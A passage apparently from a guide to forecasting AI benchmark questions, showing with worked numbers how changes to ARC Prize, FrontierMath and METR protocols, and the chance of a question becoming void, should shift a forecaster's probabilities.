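Suppose that on 1 August 2026 a forecaster gave ARC Prize a 40% chance of accepting developers' own scaffolds by the end of the year, and put the chance of an 80% score at 15% without that change and 65% with it. If the judge accepts whatever ARC Prize reports, the forecast for the loose question is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 65%, or 35%. The forecast for the tight question stays at 15%. Each ten-point increase in the probability of a change raises the loose forecast by five points.

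A publisher's changelog gives a starting estimate for the probability of a protocol change. Between the release of FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 and early October 2026, Epoch AI made three changes that could move scores, or about one every five months: the larger token budget, repairs to two problems in January 2026 and the new problem set in June. If changes occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next six months is 1 − e^(−6/5), or about 70%.

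The size of a protocol change matters as well as how often changes happen. The January repairs changed the credit for two problems out of 48, worth at most 4.2 points, so they could change the outcome of a question only if the score was close to the threshold. For a larger change, link factors from earlier changes can suggest how far scores will move. A forecaster predicting a number should then combine the ranges for the old and new protocols, and the combined forecast may have two separate peaks.

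However, a benchmark is more likely to change, or to stop producing usable scores, when models do well on it. Epoch AI raised its token budget because models were using up the old one, and METR added its warning about values above 16 hours when it added Mythos Preview.

If a question is more likely to become void under one outcome than the other, the forecast should account for that. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that some model's true horizon exceeds 24 hours by December, and that METR has a 50% chance of publishing a usable value if it does and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Assume that any published value falls on the correct side of the threshold. The question then has a 35% chance of resolving "yes", a 27% chance of resolving "no", and a 38% chance of becoming void. Most forecasting sites don't score void questions, so the forecaster should enter 35 / (35 + 27), or 56%,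 rather than 70%.
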